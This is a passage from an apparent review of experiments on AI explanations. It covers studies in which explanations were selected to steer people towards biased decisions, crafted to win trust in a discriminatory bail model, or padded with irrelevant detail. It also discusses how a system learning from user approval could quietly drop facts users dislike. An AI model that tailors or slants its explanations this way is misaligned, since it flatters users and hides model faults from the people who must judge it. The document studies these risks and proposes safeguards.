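Bauer and colleagues again interpret this as confirmation bias, because someone who updated by Bayes' rule would not give an explanation more weight just for agreeing with what they already believed. This argument assumes that the expert considers every explanation equally reliable. But the experts never learned how accurate the AI's predictions were, so a confident expert who was told that balconies lower prices could reasonably conclude that the AI was wrong. Some of the asymmetry may therefore be sensible caution. That caution would still reinforce mistaken beliefs, since an expert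 who is confidently wrong has the same reason to be cautious.

The experts also applied what they had learned to a different market. At the end, each priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany, without any help:

| What the expert had seen earlier | Few Green voters in the district | Many Green voters in the district |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 |
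| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 |

The explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne showed a price gap of about €1,265 between districts with many and few Green voters. The experts who had seen these explanations applied the pattern to Chemnitz too, assuming a gap of almost €3,000, although the AI had learned nothing about Chemnitz and different features drive prices there.

Each average comes from a small number of experts, and the effect for districts with many Green voters was only borderline significant (p < 0.1). The experts who had seen explanations were not significantly less accurate about Chemnitz. The experiment therefore shows that a belief can spread to other decisions, but it does not show that this made the decisions about Chemnitz less accurate.

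In both experiments, the explanations did not depend on who was reading them. Bauer and colleagues describe how the same explanations could still make people's beliefs diverge. For example, if explanations showed that a hiring system occasionally counted being a woman against an applicant, recruiters who already thought women were less productive would become more convinced, while the others would mostly ignore it. A system that learned from recruiters' approval would widen this gap, because it would gradually stop showing each recruiter the explanations they disagreed with.

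### Steering choices with true statements

The selection of statements in an explanation can influence what people choose, even if every statement comes from a genuine source. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, repeatedly asked 129 people to choose between three films they had not seen. A recommender system had predicted which of the three each person would like most and least. The explanation for each film consisted of four short comments from customer reviews. Usually two were positive and two negative, but for one of the films the researchers sometimes picked mostly or only positive comments, or mostly or only negative ones.

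| How often people chose the film | Balanced comments | Positive slant | Negative slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film they should like most | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| Film they should like least | 32% | 38% | 21% |

The margins of error are 7 to 9 percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference is 38% versus 21%, for the film people should have liked least. So a slanted selection of real comments could make a poor match much more or less popular.

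Unlike the recommendations, the comments were not personalised, and they described the films rather than how the recommender worked. The experiment is still relevant to personalised explanations because a system that selects content for a user can leave things out in the same way. It could do so to help the user decide, to please them or to sell them something.

### Explanations chosen to produce a decision

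*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studied whether a system could learn which explanations lead people to a particular decision. The four tasks were predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, detecting biased text, and detecting toxic text. In each task, an AI gave a prediction and an explanation with a number for each input or word.

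The researchers first recorded how 272 people responded to various explanations and trained a model of human behaviour for each task. They then used these models to choose explanations for new participants, aiming in one version to make their decisions more accurate and in another to make them unfair to a particular group. Control groups received ordinary SHAP or LIME explanations. The AI's predictions were the same for everyone, so only the explanations could cause the groups to decide differently.

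| Task | Participants in the tests | When the aim was accuracy | When the aim was bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 310 | More accurate | More unfair to women |
| Reoffending | 336 | More accurate | More unfair to Black defendants |
| Biased text | 259 | More accurate | More unfair to Democratic-leaning text |
| Toxic text | 284 | No significant difference | Borderline (p < 0.1) |

Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing error rates between groups. For example, if people wrongly predicted reoffending for 40% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 25% of the white defendants who did not, the gap would be 15 percentage points. Li and Yin also compared how often people made the opposite mistake. In each task, they report a difference on only one of the two measures, so the explanations did not make decisions more unfair on both.

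The chosen explanations were not faithful, even when they helped. The researchers produced them without access to the AI's inner workings and required only that the numbers add up to the AI's prediction. In the postcode example, the visible reasons favoured approval although the model had refused, which was a clue that something was missing. The requirement removes this clue, so a user who checked the sum would find nothing wrong.

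Participants rated the manipulated explanations about the same as the ordinary ones for transparency, usefulness, clarity, satisfaction, trust and how well they matched their own reasoning. Li and Yin conclude from this that people generally did not notice anything unusual. That is likely, but they did not ask participants whether anything seemed wrong, so some may have had doubts that the ratings didn't capture.

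If people rate made-up explanations as highly as real ones, $a$ is close to zero, and even a weak preference for agreement is enough to determine what any system that learns from their approval will learn.

Explanations written by language models may be persuasive in a similar way. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, centre or right, before and after seeing GPT-4's answer and reasons. People became more confident whether or not GPT-4's answer matched the publisher's usual leaning. The odds that they changed their answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. Some of this confidence may have been justified, because a publisher's leaning is only a rough guide to that of any one article. But where no clear right answer exists, a system that learns from approval also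 gets little corrective feedback.

### Individuals and average people

Only the first study by Lai and colleagues fitted explanations to individuals. The others show what could happen at particular steps of the approval loop:

| Study | What the explanations depended on | What it suggests about personal bias |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, personal filters | Each person's view of which words were relevant | Poor input can produce a poor filter, but decisions did not get significantly worse |
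| Lai and colleagues, shared filter | The majority view of a panel | Human judgements of relevance can help when people know the task |
| Bauer and colleagues | The case and the AI | People keep more of what confirms their beliefs |
| Balog and colleagues | The film and the researchers' chosen slant | Selecting comments can change choices |
| Li and Yin | A model of an average participant | A system can learn to steer people, here towards a bias that the researchers chose |
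| Wang and colleagues | The article and the AI | Explanations can raise confidence even when the answer is doubtful |

The evidence is strongest for the last step of the loop, in which agreeable explanations strengthen existing beliefs. The only evidence in these studies for the first step, in which people approve of explanations because they agree with them, is the rejected words in the film reviews. Li and Yin's results make it plausible that a system could learn from such approvals, but their models used data from 42 to 80 people per task, who each made 15 decisions. One person might give too few answers to learn from, as seemed to happen in the 2024 follow-up to ML-PIE.

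None of these experiments let a system keep learning from a user's approval and then checked what the user believed. A direct test could use loan officers and a model that relies on postcodes. The officers would first say which inputs they think matter. For half of them, the system would learn from the explanations they approve, and for the other half, from those approved by an officer with different views. If the feedback loop exists, postcodes should gradually disappear from the explanations shown to officers in the first group who consider them irrelevant. Compared with officers in the second group who hold the same view, these officers should then be worse at predicting which applicants the model will refuse.

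## Experiments on trust: when explanations make a model seem justified

A loan officer who never sees the postcode in an explanation may also come to trust the bank's model more than they should. People reasonably treat an explanation that makes sense to them as evidence that the model is sound. Fitting explanations to the user can make that evidence worthless without the user noticing.

Suppose a user thinks a model is equally likely to be sound or unsound, where an unsound model relies on things it shouldn't. Explanations make sense to this user 80% of the time if the model is sound and 40% of the time if it is unsound. After one explanation that makes sense, Bayes' rule gives

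$$\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.8}{0.4}=2,$$

so the probability that the model is sound rises from 50% to 67%. An explanation that made no sense would have lowered it to 25%.

Now suppose the system learns what the user likes, and its explanations make sense 95% of the time for both kinds of model. An explanation that makes sense is then no evidence at all, and the user should stay at 50%. But a user who doesn't know about the fitting still assumes the old rates and moves to 67%. The user's average belief that the model is sound changes as follows:

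| | If the model is sound | If the model is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Without fitting | 58% | 42% |
| With fitting, user unaware | 65% | 65% |

The user now trusts both models more and can no longer tell them apart. The error also grows with repetition. If the user treated each explanation as separate evidence, three sensible ones in a row would raise their trust to 89%.

Fitting explanations to readers could instead help them tell sound models from unsound ones. Imagine that, with plainer language, 95% of explanations of sound models made sense, but only 30% of explanations of unsound models did, because their faults were easier to see. A reader who was 50% confident that a model was sound would then be justified in moving to 76% after seeing an explanation that made sense. How much such an explanation should raise trust depends on the ratio between the two rates, which an experiment can't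 measure if it includes only sound models or only unsound ones.

### Law students and a biased bail model

In an early experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built explanations to win trust that a model did not deserve. They showed 47 law students 37 facts about defendants and asked which ones a model should use to predict whether someone would flee or reoffend on bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often chose previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students had chosen most often.

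Of these students, 41 then saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations. They said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Predictions that matched the model's | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
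| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but an increase from 9.1% to 88% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The third explanation could match the model so well because other facts in the data correlate with race and gender, so checking it against the model's predictions would not have exposed it. The researchers had told the students that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but this did not help much.

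The rules in the third explanation make the same prediction as the model for about 98% of defendants, so anyone who objected to how the model treated people would have nearly as much reason to object to the rules. The students seem to have reacted to the names of the inputs, and they said so in writing when the researchers asked for their reasons.

Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanations to deceive, fitting them to the majority view of a group. A system that learned from each user's approval could produce the same kind of explanation without anyone intending it.

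### Accurate but irrelevant details

Explanations can also lead people to trust a model without good reason, even when every detail is accurate and the explanations aren't personalised. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, asked 83 people to judge whether eight candidates would pass the US bar exam. They had help from a model that predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was right for 93.7% of the candidates in the data, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right for 94.8%.

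One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and basic information about where the model came from. A second group also saw statistics on its accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus short profiles of three similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate with others. The short profiles gave the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

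The third group followed the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. It also had a higher rate of overreliance (89.3% versus 75.3%). Its average trust score for the model was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the least-informed group raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's full rule, and only three people got part of it.

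The evidence on fairness is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Correll and colleagues asked four questions about bias and ethics, and the groups differed significantly only on the question about race. The least-informed group rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9 out of 7, while the other two groups rated it at 4.8.

In the odds example's terms, most of the added material had a ratio of 1. The charts described the candidates, so they would have looked the same beside a good model and should not have changed anyone's view of this one.

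Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested explanations that were close to empty. Fifty people chose a driving route on a map that showed how long each route took. An assistant then recommended a route that served its own interests, typically a longer one, and they chose again. Four versions of the assistant used different styles of explanation, and a fifth only ranked the routes by speed in a table:

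| Style | How often people changed their choice |
|---|---|
| Long, general discussion of route planning | Over 43% |
| Comparison with even slower routes | Over 43% |
| Flattery about the user's good taste | 18% |
| Formulas for travel time | 15% |
| Table of routes, without an explanation | 10.7% |

The table roughly shows the effect of a bad recommendation by itself, although it also made the faster route easier to spot. Length and selective comparison added a lot to this effect, while flattery, the most personal of the styles, added little. When participants could choose an assistant for their own car, 40% picked the long-winded one and 4% picked the flattering one.

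### Perceived and actual understanding

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested how people respond when a language model adds a written explanation to a chart. The study showed 128 people seven charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME, once without text and once with an explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the chart and some background on the model being explained. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how that model worked and whether they trusted its prediction. The text raised average perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

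The researchers did not test whether anyone understood the models better. They acknowledge that the text may have improved understanding or created an illusion of it, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for future work. The distinction matters because Nimmo and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well people thought they understood a classifier and how well they actually understood it.

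In the study's statistical analysis, perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. If that understanding was an illusion, much of the extra trust was probably unjustified. But each participant gave both ratings while looking at the same page, so a good overall impression of the page could have raised both.

Some of the text did not explain the model at all. One chart highlighted a suspected defect on a circuit board, and the text beside it cited an earlier study in which such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. The researchers had asked the language model to include accuracy improvements like this. Perceived understanding rose more for this chart than for any other, by 0.53 points. A good track record is a legitimate reason to trust a tool, but it doesn't explain how the tool works.

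Participants may also have skimmed the text. The explanations had six parts, but participants spent only about 5% longer on pages that included them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The seven charts came from published studies and standard examples, and none of the models was deliberately faulty. The experiment therefore can't show whether the text would have raised trust in an unsound model just as much.

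### Reasons for and against an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. Most participants could not check the answers themselves because the problems were too hard.

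There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
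| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The last column shows false trust as Palod and colleagues define it. The group that saw only the answer had the highest rate, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust. One-sided arguments made people accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones.

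Showing arguments for and against an answer gave the best result on both wrong-answer measures. This format is a promising safeguard, but the evidence is limited. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance. Summaries also helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones, though to a smaller degree, which contradicts the researchers' claim that only arguments for and against did so. People who said they already knew the answer judged correctly 61.5% of the time when shown both sides and 80.0% when shown the answer alone, though there were probably few such cases.

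There is good reason to expect the format to help. A language model can write a convincing case for almost any answer, so a convincing case is weak evidence that the answer is right. Objections may be more informative. Suppose an objection convinces the user 30% of the time when the answer is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. An unconvincing objection then raises the probability that the answer is right from 50% to about 64%. But this requires the system to put equal effort into both sides. A system trained on users' approval might learn to write weak objections to answers the user already liked.

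Users might not choose the explanation that gave both sides, even though it seemed to protect people best. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for both sides and 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different language model, which had no part in producing the answer, wrote the one-sided argument afterwards. A system that selected explanations by these ratings would drop the two-sided format.

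Other recent results on explained advice are mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, but the difference was not significant. According to the paper, these results should not be taken to show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, in which AI recommendations with reasons may have led to worse decisions than recommendations alone.

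In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in an experiment that people were most vulnerable to deliberately misleading explanations if they were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI highly.

### Fitting explanations to each person

Most of these experiments gave everyone in a group the same explanation. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) secretly fitted explanations of a model's predictions to each of 167 people, which is closer to the problem in the odds example.

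Participants first made decisions without AI, from which the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to different criteria. They then made 50 further decisions, each time choosing first by themselves and again after seeing the AI's prediction and an explanation. The predictions were always the original ones, but the explanations mixed the AI's criteria with the participant's:

$$\text{criteria shown}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{AI's criteria}+\alpha\times\text{user's criteria}.$$

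For example, suppose postcode has half the weight in the bank's model and none in the loan officer's own judgement. At an $\alpha$ of 0.75, it would have only an eighth of the weight in the explanation.

The effects depended on the task. When people predicted someone's income, or whether someone would want a second date, they agreed with the AI significantly more often at an $\alpha$ of 0.75 or above. In the dating task, agreement also rose at 0.25. When people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose. A developer who looked only at decisions in this last task would not have seen that people trusted the AI more for reasons that were partly their own.

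Wang and colleagues also found that when people classified news articles with GPT-4's help, their opinions of the AI depended partly on whether its explanations matched their views.

Yang and colleagues compared how often people agreed with the AI, but not how often they were right to. More agreement isn't necessarily worse, because the AI may have been right more often than the participants. The study also varied the fit of the explanation without comparing sound and unsound models, so it shows that fitting the explanation can increase trust, but not how much of the increase was undeserved.

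### An assistant that argues against experts

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found no such benefit from tailoring. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

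The assistant gave every participant the same prewritten arguments. For half of them, it framed the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A nurse, for example, might have read a comparison between the barrier's sensors and patient monitoring. Independently of this framing, half the participants got a warm version with greetings, praise and emojis.

The neutral, untailored assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. With both, it was 3.6 points less persuasive than the neutral version, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither tailoring nor warmth significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant.

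Decisions hardly depended on the version. In every group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. The plain arguments were therefore enough to reverse many decisions, at least in a made-up case where people had no previous opinion and nothing to lose.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that tailoring and praise may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that references to the user's background may have diluted the arguments. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer. After the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant, but their interaction was. This makes it safer to conclude that tailoring did not help than that it backfired.

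Research on political persuasion has also produced conflicting results, which Yazan and colleagues review. In three experiments by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot adapted its messages to each person's political preferences, which a later analysis found to be its most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a control group without personalised messages and found no significant difference. A study with 77,000 participants also found personalisation ineffective. But a personalised version of GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans on a wide range of political topics.

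The studies may conflict partly because they used different comparisons. If every participant receives personalised messages, researchers can easily mistake the effect of good arguments for an effect of personalisation. A comparison with human persuaders can't separate the two effects by itself either. The studies also used different information to personalise messages, from demographic details to existing opinions.

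None of these studies directly tests whether fitted explanations make an unsound model seem justified. Yazan and colleagues tailored arguments about a budget, not explanations of a model. Yang and colleagues fitted explanations of a model to individuals but did not test whether users could still recognise a bad model. Lakkaraju and Bastani used a bad model, as did Correll and colleagues, but neither team fitted explanations to individuals. An experiment could show each participant explanations of a sound model and an unsound one, fitted to the individual for half the participants and unfitted for the rest. If the argument in the odds example is right, fitting would bring the two models' trust ratings closer together.

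### Fixing the content and varying the wording

One safeguard is to let the system adapt how it words an explanation but not which reasons and numbers it includes. In the loan example, the officer would always see that the postcode contributed −0.35, in either technical or plain wording. The system could then no longer leave out the one fact that should make the officer doubt the model because the officer dislikes postcodes.

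The two experiments on individual tailoring are consistent with this safeguard. Yang and colleagues changed which criteria people saw, and agreement rose in two of three tasks. Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments the same, and tailoring did not make them more persuasive. But the experiments also used different tasks and measured different outcomes. Yang and colleagues kept the tailoring secret, while Yazan and colleagues told participants about it in advance, and the assistant mentioned their backgrounds in its answers. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed.

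Showing everyone the same content can still mislead them if the content is poor. For example, every student who saw Lakkaraju and Bastani's third explanation saw the same rules. Designers have to choose content because it describes the model faithfully, and they should do so before they know what users would like to read.

Wording can also change the message readers take from the same facts. In the loan example, "your postcode was the main reason for the refusal" and "several factors, including location, affected the result" are both true, but only the first makes the problem obvious. A program that checks whether the numbers match would accept either, so designers would also need to specify which reason comes first and how strongly the text describes it.

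A doctor and a patient may need different facts about the same prediction, so a complete ban on varying the content would have drawbacks. As a compromise, designers could let the system add facts for a particular user but never remove any. This would still carry a risk, because Correll and colleagues added only accurate information in their experiment and still increased trust in a discriminatory model. Additions should help the user judge the model, for example by comparing its accuracy with that of a trivial rule.

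### Telling users about the fitting

In the odds example, the user was misled because they didn't know the explanations were fitted. A user who knew that explanations made sense 95% of the time for both sound and unsound models would stay at 50%. Disclosure therefore solves the problem in principle, but a general notice such as "we personalise our explanations" doesn't include the rates. Suppose a user reads the notice and thinks there is an even chance that the system fitted this particular explanation. They would then expect a sensible explanation 87.5% of the time from a sound model and 67.5% from an unsound one, so seeing one would still move them to 56%.

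Naming the change would be more useful, for example: "This explanation leaves out your least preferred input, postcode, which counted against the applicant." The officer could then use the missing fact to judge the model.

People seem to want to be told when explanations are adjusted. After their experiment, Yang and colleagues told participants what they had done and asked for their opinions. For predictions of reoffending, 71.8% of participants objected to adjusting explanations in this way, 95.2% said users should be told, and 64.7% said disclosure should be mandatory. Participants also wanted disclosure in the tasks where they found the adjustment more acceptable.

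It is less clear whether disclosure works. The tailored assistant in the flood experiment was open about its tailoring and was less persuasive when neutral in tone, but the experiment had no comparison group with secret tailoring. Participants also didn't know that the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue against the experts, which was arguably more important to disclose. Warning the law students about correlations did not stop most of them from trusting the biased model when its explanation left out race and gender.

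Users could check more for themselves if they could also question the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate. The students also had to think of the right questions, but they had objected to the use of race and gender from the start. A loan officer who objects to the use of postcodes would probably know to ask about them too.
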